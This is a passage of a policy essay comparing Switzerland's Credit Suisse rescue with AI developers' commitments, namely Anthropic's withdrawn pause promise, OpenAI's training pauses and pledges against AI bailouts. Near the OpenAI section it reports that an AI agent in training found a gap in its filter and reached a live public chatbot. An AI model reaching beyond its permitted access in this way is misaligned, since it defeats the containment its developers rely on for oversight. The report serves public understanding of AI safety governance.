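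The authorities announced the takeover on Sunday, March 19. According to the Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), which the finance ministry commissioned, the SNB offered the two banks up to CHF 250 billion in credit, of which the federal government guaranteed CHF 100 billion. The government also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on some of Credit Suisse's assets. FINMA ordered the bank to write off about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds.

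| | Takeover by UBS | Restructuring by FINMA |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | received UBS shares | would have lost everything |
| Holders of AT1 bonds (CHF 16 billion) | lost everything | would have lost everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds (CHF 57 billion) | kept their bonds | would have received shares instead |
| Large loans from the central bank | yes | yes |
| State guarantee against losses on assets | up to CHF 9 billion | none |
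| If it had failed | bail-in bonds still available | bankruptcy |

UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023, and the government earned CHF 200 million from its guarantees. As with Continental Illinois, the final cost is a poor measure of the risk the state took on that weekend. The Expert Group considered a loss on the CHF 9 billion guarantee a real possibility at the time.

The government also had to change the law, because shareholders of both banks would normally have voted on a merger and could have stopped it. CDBF, the University of Geneva's centre for banking and financial law, explained the next day that a hastily added article let the two boards decide, with FINMA's approval replacing the shareholder votes. In a weekend, the Swiss government removed the same obstacle that had blocked Barclays' purchase of Lehman Brothers in 2008, the need for a shareholder vote.

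### Why the authorities chose the takeover

A week later Keller-Sutter said winding down Credit Suisse under the plan would have been legally possible. "In practice, however, the economic damage would be considerable," she added in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). She also said it was "clearly not the time to experiment", according to Swissinfo. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the SNB, thought that starting a resolution in such unstable markets could have set off a global financial crisis.

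Keller-Sutter said on another occasion that without determined intervention Credit Suisse would have gone bankrupt on Monday and the Swiss economy would probably have collapsed (Dawn, 2023). That is a good argument against doing nothing but a weaker one against the restructuring, which would also have been a determined intervention and would have given the bank about CHF 73 billion of new capital.

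Most of the people the Expert Group interviewed from foreign authorities and private institutions thought that the authorities could have overcome the plan's risks. They considered a global crisis much less likely than Jordan did. Foreign supervisors had rehearsed the plan and were ready to support it, and some were surprised or even disappointed that Switzerland did not use it. But they would not have had to answer for a failure, and the Expert Group accepts that a more pessimistic view was also justifiable.

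One risk came from American law. Turning bonds into shares counts as issuing new securities, which a company must register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission unless an exemption applies. Nobody can register an issue over a weekend, and the commission doesn't generally confirm exemptions in advance. FINMA had worked with the commission and was reasonably confident that the conversion would qualify, but no global bank had ever tried such a conversion.

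A plan that would probably work can still be too risky to use. In the two-date model at d = 0.5, giving way costs society 20 and refusing costs 50. Suppose a resolution plan cuts the cost of refusing to 15 if it works but leaves it at 50 if it fails, and the chance of failure is f. Refusing then has an expected cost of

15(1 − f) + 50f = 15 + 35f,

which is more than 20 whenever f is above one in seven. An authority that thinks the plan has an 80% chance of working would still give way. The numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree that a plan would probably work can disagree about using it.

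Lack of experience makes this worse. Keller-Sutter noted that Switzerland would have been the first country to wind down a global bank. Every government has this reason to let another go first, and as long as they all wait, nobody learns how well such plans work.

FINMA also argued for trying the takeover first. If the takeover had failed to calm the markets, the bail-in bonds would still have been there to protect other creditors, whereas if the restructuring had failed, only bankruptcy would have been left. This argument is sensible, but it would apply in almost any crisis with a willing buyer.

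A bank can be sold without sparing its bondholders, as Washington Mutual was in 2008. FINMA could have ordered a transfer of Credit Suisse's business as part of a restructuring and imposed losses on bondholders. It decided against this because the Swiss transfer power was mainly meant for smaller domestic banks, and nobody had used it on a global one. The Expert Group suspects that the resolution plan was too inflexible, and suggests that a temporary bridge bank might have given FINMA more time to deal with the legal risks or find buyers.

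It is also unclear who made the decision. FINMA alone has the legal power to start a resolution, but only the SNB can supply the cash a resolution needs, and it is not obliged to lend. The Expert Group calls this a de facto veto, though it found no sign that the SNB had threatened to withhold the money. All three authorities said they preferred the takeover.

The takeover doesn't prove that the plan would have failed, or that the authorities would have avoided it if UBS had been unwilling. But creditors care about whether the authorities will carry out a plan as well as whether they can. Several of the Expert Group's interviewees thought that certain foreign supervisors were now less confident that Switzerland could and would carry out a resolution of UBS. Aymo Brunetti, an economist known as the father of the Swiss rules, said that the rescue had severely weakened their credibility, according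 to The Swiss Times' *CS crisis* (2024).

There is less evidence that the prospect of a rescue made anyone careless beforehand. The price of insurance against a Credit Suisse default rose far above that of similar banks during 2022, so creditors were worried about losing money. Depositors ran, which they would have had little reason to do if they had been sure of protection. The authorities broke with their plan because refusing a rescue looked too harmful, as in the two-date model, but the bank's troubles seem to have had causes other than the expectation of a rescue.

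### The earlier refusals

By March 2023, refusing to rescue Credit Suisse would have been dangerous under any plan. The authorities had earlier chances to say no to it, when less was at stake, particularly over the parent bank's capital.

A parent bank can pay for its subsidiaries with its owners' money or with borrowed money. If it borrows, a fall in the subsidiaries' value quickly reduces its own capital. While parliament was discussing the post-2008 rules, the large Swiss banks argued that strict requirements for the parent would force the whole group to hold more capital than intended. From 2013 the rules therefore provided for relief. FINMA says that it had always been critical of this relief and that legislators obliged it to grant it, although under the ordinance it reprints, FINMA "may" grant relief.

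In 2017 FINMA replaced this relief with a stricter regime, but gave the banks ten years to meet it in full. It also gave Credit Suisse a concession, later known as the regulatory filter. New accounting rules required a bank to value each subsidiary separately, but the filter let Credit Suisse keep valuing its subsidiaries as a group when it calculated its capital.

Suppose the parent's books show two subsidiaries at 50 each, but one is now worth 70 and the other 30. If the parent values them separately, it must write down the second by 20, and its capital falls by 20. It can't count the gain on the first, because its books can't show a subsidiary at more than cost. If it values them together, they are still worth 100, so its capital doesn't change.

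The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024), which Switzerland's parliament set up to examine the authorities' conduct, could not understand why FINMA had granted the filter. The filter was legal, but its effect was far larger than expected. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements to the end only because FINMA had eased them. Without the filter, it would have missed them slightly in 2021 and by a wide margin in 2022.

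FINMA had reasonable grounds for the concession, since the bank was already restructuring its investment bank and a large write-down would have made that harder. FINMA later hired outside experts to check the valuations and reduced the amount the bank could count several times. But the concession let the bank put off raising capital while investors might still have provided it. By autumn 2022 the bank's share price was so low that its managers thought a large capital increase was impossible, and they asked FINMA for more relief.

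At that point FINMA ruled out significant further relief, and the bank agreed to raise CHF 4 billion and cut costs and bonuses. But FINMA also granted some temporary relief and offered to let the bank fall below its capital requirements for a time, though the bank didn't take up the offer. If FINMA had applied the rules in full by then, frightened customers might have learned that the bank was short of capital. Each concession made the next refusal more dangerous, as the forbearance of American supervisors had in the 1980s.

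FINMA also lacked penalties of a useful size. Between 2018 and 2022 it reviewed Credit Suisse on site 108 times and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. It could reprimand the bank, demand more capital or restrict some of its business, but it could not impose fines. To hold a banking licence, a bank must guarantee proper business conduct, and the Parliamentary Investigation Committee regrets that FINMA never withdrew its recognition that Credit Suisse did so. Withdrawing it would have been a drastic step against a bank of this size, and the managers probably did not expect it.

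### What the inquiry said in the authorities' defence

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee held 79 hearings and blamed the crisis on years of mismanagement by the bank's directors and executives, who had defied many interventions by FINMA. It criticised the authorities but found no misconduct by them that had caused the crisis, and it credited them with preventing a global financial crisis in March 2023.

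The first of these findings is persuasive. The filter hid a weakness at the parent bank, but it did not cause the scandals or the losses. FINMA also concluded that the parent's weak capital had limited the bank's options but had not caused the loss of confidence. A stricter supervisor might have forced the bank to raise capital sooner, but customers could still have left.

The claim about a global crisis is harder to judge. Markets calmed down quickly after the takeover, and letting Credit Suisse run out of money would very probably have caused serious damage, but neither point shows what would have happened under the resolution plan. The committee could not establish which option the authorities would have chosen if the takeover had fallen through.

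The committee also blamed the government for being slow to create a legal basis for state-guaranteed central bank loans. It argued that with this basis in place, the authorities could have acted to restore confidence in autumn 2022 without emergency law. If so, part of the harm that refusing a bailout would have caused in March 2023 came from a legal gap that the government could have closed years earlier.

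### The capital rule for UBS

The government has since proposed that UBS back the full value of its foreign subsidiaries with CET1, the safest form of capital, which is essentially the owners' own money. Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026) reports that UBS wanted to use AT1 bonds for part of this, an arrangement its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called "bearable".

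On September 23, 2026, the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, voted 29 to 16 for 90% backing with CET1 (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). The economic committee of the lower house, the National Council, agreed on November 24 by 13 votes to 12. *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that UBS expects to need about $16 billion of extra capital. The Swiss Bankers Association immediately attacked the decision, warning of harm far beyond UBS, and appealed to the full National Council, which had not yet voted as of November 25.

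FINMA's account of Credit Suisse suggests how such a rule could make a future refusal cheaper. Suppose a parent bank has a foreign subsidiary worth 100 and holds exactly the capital that it needs. If the subsidiary loses L in value, the parent's capital falls by L. If the rule requires backing for a share k of the subsidiary's value, the amount of capital it needs also falls, by kL. The parent is then short by

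(1 − k)L.

With a loss of 30, the parent would have a shortfall of 15 at 50% backing, 3 at 90% and zero at full backing.

This matters because rescuing or restructuring a bank usually means selling or shrinking parts of it, often at a loss. In 2022 Credit Suisse wanted to cut back its investment bank, but this reduced the value of its subsidiaries, which weakened the parent. A parent with 90% backing could sell a foreign business at a low price and keep most of the capital it needs. It would be less likely to need a rescue, and a restructuring by FINMA would be more likely to work. In the example with the resolution plan, f would be lower.

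Credit Suisse's history also supports using CET1 instead of AT1 bonds. The bank could skip interest on its AT1 bonds and delay repaying them, but it always paid the interest, even in loss-making years, and always repaid the bonds at the first opportunity. It feared that doing otherwise would alarm investors. In June 2022 it even replaced one bond with another that carried a much higher interest rate than the old one would have. The AT1 bonds absorbed losses only once the bank was already collapsing.

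More capital alone would not have stopped the run, since customers left Credit Suisse for other reasons and a bank can run out of cash while it still has capital. The rule could also be weakened, as the earlier ones were. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that government and parliament had given too much weight to the large banks' concerns, especially from 2015 on, and a majority of one in committee suggests that those concerns still have influence. But if a later government abandoned its promise to refuse a bailout in a crisis, UBS would still have the capital it had already raised.

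The takeover has made it harder for the Swiss government to refuse to rescue UBS. UBS is now the only global bank based in Switzerland, and it is far larger relative to its home economy than other large banks are. In 2023 it had about CHF 100 billion of bail-in bonds, so converting them would have hit investors much harder than converting the CHF 57 billion at Credit Suisse. No other large Swiss bank is left to buy it. In Schelling's house example, losing an option made the buyer's threat believable, but if UBS were failing, the Swiss government could still use emergency law, and it would have more reason to do so than in 2023.

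## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, promised to stop training or releasing its models if they became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them. Anthropic was promising to refuse itself something, whereas the Swiss authorities had to decide whether to refuse help to a bank that other people ran. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had to carry it out.

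### What the 2023 policy required

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy dealt with catastrophes that an AI model directly caused, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic left level 4 undefined, but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

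Each level required certain safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them. Anthropic could release the model only if experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If the company could not meet these requirements in time, it would pause.

The pause depended on a set of tests, which Anthropic would run each time the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the level that worried it. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of computing power, the tests should give a warning from 100 units upwards. If they gave no warning at 99 units, Anthropic would run them again at 396, which is still well below 600.

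If a test produced a warning and safeguards were missing, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it decided that the test was too cautious, it could write new tests and continue. So even the first version of the promise left the company some discretion over what would trigger a pause.

Anthropic also tried to make a pause affordable. It promised to manage its finances to support one, and its customers would keep the models they already had. But the policy was not a commitment in the strict sense, because Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

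### How the exception for rivals grew

At first Anthropic allowed an exception to its promise to pause only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, AI had to be useful in preventing the catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments first. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

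The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), contained a much broader exception, again in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The other developer no longer had to be a rogue state, and no catastrophe had to be imminent. The document still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, as did a minor revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

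Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

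| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | pause training or delay release | interim safeguards first, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | no general promise to pause |
| If rivals are less careful | no exception outside an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic promises to delay only in two special cases |

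The new version kept the level 3 safeguards, which Anthropic had put in place in May 2025, and the yearly outside check on whether the company follows its own procedures. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by most states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also added public Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. A new public Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

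If Anthropic can't show that the risk from a highly capable model is under control, it still promises to delay the model in two cases. One is when it has a clear lead over everyone else. The other is when all its close competitors have strong safeguards, which it would then have to match. If Anthropic is level with two competitors and one of them is careless, neither case applies, so a single careless competitor releases it from both promises.

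Later versions have not restored the general promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no promise requires it. This is discretion in Barro's sense rather than a commitment. However, April's version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

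### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, so he is defending his own decision. But parts of his account are unflattering to the company, and these are the most useful for understanding how a promise like this can fail.

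Karnofsky thinks the policy worked fairly well at level 3. Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. This required work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made jailbreak resistance a goal that everyone knew the leadership supported. He doubts the company would have achieved as much without the policy.

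People at Anthropic understood level 4, by contrast, to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then without pausing development, perhaps for years. Anthropic (2026) made a related point when it announced version 3.0, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the very highest level of security was "currently not possible".

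A finding that a model had crossed the line would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky expected it to bring the public little benefit. He reports enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it did.

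Karnofsky also came to think that binding promises are harder to get right than he had assumed. Whether a rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing or the right thing later depends on how well its writers foresaw the situation. He accepts that a lone pause might sometimes be wise, for instance to alert governments, but doubts that anyone could specify in advance when. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe or convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused then might look alarmist while its competitors caught up.

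### Why a costly refusal puts pressure on the trigger

Karnofsky's account suggests that a promise to refuse can fail without anyone openly breaking it. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do harm of 100, and that declaring a model dangerous costs the company c. If the assessors think the chance of danger is p, and they let the cost influence them, they will declare the model dangerous only when

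100p > c.

At level 3, a declaration means building safeguards that the company can afford, so c might be 5 and the assessors will act on any chance above 5%. At level 4, it means a long pause, so c might be 60 and they will act only on a chance above 60%. If the evidence suggests a chance of 30%, they will find that the model has crossed the line at level 3 but not at level 4, so the more severe consequence makes the finding less likely. Assessors should ignore c and report p, but this is difficult when the evidence is unclear and their colleagues' plans depend on the answer.

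Anthropic's behaviour at level 3 fits this pattern. It applied the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. So the company acted on weak evidence when the burden of doing so was manageable.

By early 2026, it took a good deal of judgement to decide whether a model had crossed a different threshold, the ability to automate AI research. On February 10 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". This is weaker evidence of distortion than it may seem, because if the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals, and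 it published a report on the subject anyway.

The 2024 policy had a partial remedy. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so doubt favoured caution. But Anthropic still decided what evidence was sufficient. A company under pressure can also loosen the safeguards. In the month it activated level 3, Anthropic expanded the kinds of employee whose thefts level 3 security didn't have to stop. It argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on theft by a few insiders, which may well be right. But an outsider would find it hard to tell such a correction from a change made for convenience. The same difficulty arose with FINMA's capital relief, which kept Credit Suisse above a limit it would otherwise have missed.

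Anthropic has since revised the threshold for automated research more than once. Under the July 2026 definition, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, double the rate would mean 81-fold growth. If automation doubled the rate but a chip shortage halved it again, progress would look normal. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in that case, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The definition is defensible, but whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on details that few outsiders will read.

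If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, Anthropic should more readily acknowledge that it has met a threshold now that doing so no longer leads to a general pause. In November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. This fits his view, though the evidence of acceleration had also grown. METR judged that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration, so a company may have reasons to play down such findings even when no pause depends on them.

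### What two GovAI researchers objected to

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say their first reaction to the change was rather negative. They thought that Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise, because releasing one in breach of it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that even a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high will get the same reaction.

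Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies since 2023, and Williams and Freund also worry that some might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken theirs without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

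But they came to a more positive view after looking more closely. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. In their view, the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception for rivals. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

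This argument is persuasive if Anthropic could only have promised to pause for as long as it took. But it could have promised something smaller, such as a pause of a few weeks after a serious incident. Williams and Freund suggest other modest promises, including minimum staffing for safety work and board approval before releasing very capable models. Such promises would deter less, but Anthropic would have less reason to break them.

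### Three ways to read the withdrawal

On one reading, the promise was time-inconsistent because it was attractive in 2023, when a pause was a distant possibility, but became unattractive as the models improved and competitors stayed close. Anthropic then withdrew it before it required a pause, like Strotz's spender settling for a plan he will follow. The company gained from the promise in the meantime, since by its own account the policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones and led to better safeguards.

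The refusal cost, however, differed from the one in the banking cases. A pause would not have cut off anyone's existing service, so *d*, society's dependence, was close to zero. Anthropic would mainly have lost ground to competitors, which would have hurt it commercially. The company argues that this would also be a loss for everyone else.

That argument depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

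1 − 0.95⁴,

or about 18.5%. If one developer stops and the others don't change, the chance falls to about 14.3%. If its absence leads each of the other three to run a risk of 7%, perhaps because nobody is setting an example, the chance rises to about 19.6%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it pushes each competitor's risk above roughly 6.6%. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of this effect, and its case for the withdrawal needs the effect to be fairly large.

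There is little sign that competitors took more risks beforehand because they expected Anthropic to back down, as banks may take more risks when they expect a rescue. Anthropic's own staff were the most likely to respond to such an expectation, since they would have less reason to finish safeguards on time if they thought a pause would never happen. Karnofsky thinks they were motivated mostly by the fear of public embarrassment and annoyed managers anyway.

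The promise can also be read as having always been conditional on what rivals did, but the text supports this only from October 2024. The footnote in the first version directly rejected rivals' actions as an excuse. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself.

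The remaining possibility is that Anthropic corrected a bad rule after learning more. It did learn that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped and that governments were slower to act. This explains much of the change at level 4, where the company had promised to meet a standard before knowing whether it could. It explains less of the concern about competitors, since METR had already discussed the danger of careful developers slowing down while others rushed ahead when it introduced such policies in 2023. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news either. The withdrawal therefore seems to have been partly a correction and partly a case of time inconsistency, in which a foreseeable disadvantage became harder to accept as it came closer.

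### OpenAI's two pauses

In February 2026 Karnofsky did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, did slow down briefly.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even during development. In hacking, a model reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. It slowed Astra's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence.

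The first training pause followed on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked its new safety work to the finding about Astra and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while strengthening its safeguards. Axios put the pause at two weeks. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules at the time.

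The second pause was broader. On September 20 an AI agent in training was practising searches on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the filter that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The company explained that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training.

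These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work while its competitors continue. But they were much easier than the pause that Anthropic had feared. A two-year pause would be about 66 times as long as the one in September. OpenAI also knew roughly what it had to repair, and an agent that has reached the internet is harder to dismiss than an ambiguous test result. Only the slowdown of Astra clearly followed from a rule written beforehand. OpenAI seems to have decided on the September pause at the time, so the pause is better evidence of the company's caution than of its ability to keep a difficult promise. At both companies, the people who wanted the models also decided whether to stop, because no outside supervisor with power over them was involved.

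### The proposal for agreed limits

If the main drawback of a pause is falling behind competitors, an agreement that also slows them would reduce it. OpenAI had already said that it would advocate international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. On November 30, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

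The suggested measure was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. A limit would therefore be a number that no company's model could go below without approved safeguards. Such a limit would leave less room for judgement than Anthropic's thresholds did.

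Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit on perplexity to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, presumably because that can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Engineers would then still put pressure on a precise trigger by looking for ways around it.

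Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. An agreement among all the leading developers could bring about one of them, because all of Anthropic's close competitors would then have strong safeguards. By early December the companies had not agreed on a measure, and if one developer stayed out, the others could still have the same reason to carry on.

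## Promises not to rescue AI companies

American officials and legislators have promised that taxpayers won't rescue an AI company that runs out of money. This promise closely resembles the ones about banks, but it is still untested because no leading AI company has failed.

### The "backstop" remark and the reply

In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, asked OpenAI's chief executive whether the federal government might end up insuring AI companies, as it does nuclear power plants. Altman replied that the government is in effect the "insurer of last resort" for anything big enough, as past financial crises had shown, and that he expected it to fill that role for AI. However, he did not want the government to write OpenAI's insurance policies.

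On November 5 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", The Edge Singapore reported. According to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*, she wrote on LinkedIn within hours that the word "backstop" had muddied her point that government and industry both had to help build industrial capacity.

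Her original wording described a loan guarantee, which is stronger than a bailout. If the government guarantees a loan, the lender no longer needs extra interest to cover the risk of default, and taxpayers bear the expected loss instead. The guarantee is also a binding commitment to rescue, because if the borrower fails, the government has to pay even if it would then prefer not to.

On November 6 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the United States had at least five major companies building the most advanced models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls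 on governments to build AI infrastructure* reports that he also said that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail and other companies would carry on. A day later unnamed officials said that a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Altman's remarks before and after the row are compatible, since in October he was predicting what a government would do and in November he was saying what it should do. He had also told Cowen that he meant "insurer of last resort" in a different sense from Cowen's, though he didn't fully explain the difference. But a lender cares mainly about the prediction, because a government can rescue a borrower who sincerely doesn't want it.

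### What the White House promise left open

Sacks ruled out a bailout, but governments can also help companies long before they are in trouble. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, and to use the Defense Production Act to provide grants or loan guarantees. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists support the government has already given, including direct investments in AI companies and a $1 billion loan towards reopening the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, describe a bill on building permits as a bailout.

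Most of this is not a bailout in the sense used here, because the companies receiving it aren't failing. But it can still make a later refusal harder by helping the industry grow.

Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to step in. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubts that an actual bailout is the main aim. Leicht argues that OpenAI gains more from the impression that a bailout would come, which reassures investors and makes politicians hesitate to withdraw their support for AI. If Leicht is right, Friar's remark hurt the company by provoking a public denial, which made a rescue somewhat less likely because officials would now have to go back on a clear statement.

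But the statement binds nobody, and Sacks soon left the post. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was warning against giving the government shares in leading AI companies, while President Trump hinted that he liked the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders had also proposed public stakes. A stake would give the public part of any profits, but it would also make refusing a rescue more expensive, because the government would lose its own investment if the company failed.

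### Warnings and promises in 2026

In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector too big to fail. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that large technology companies had committed nearly $2.4 trillion to AI spending. Much of the money is borrowed, and chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers have invested in one another. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned that an AI crash could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did.

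Campaigners want politicians to rule out a rescue in advance. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. The AI Now Institute asks Congress to send the message in the title of its paper, *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail*.

In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) promised in November not to rescue AI companies. He expects nearly $1 trillion of investment in AI this year and wants companies to understand that taxpayers won't cover their losses. He also recalls the 2008 financial crisis, when officials first assured Congress that the trouble in the mortgage market was contained, then begged it for an industry-wide rescue, which members of both parties reluctantly approved.

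Schiff tells this story as a warning, but it also gives good reason to doubt his promise, because a future Congress could give way on AI just as reluctantly. His other proposal may be more useful. He wants regulators to reduce risk and debt before a crisis, including at regional banks and pension funds. That would reduce the damage from refusing a bailout, even if nobody believed the promise.

### Whether the promise has legal force

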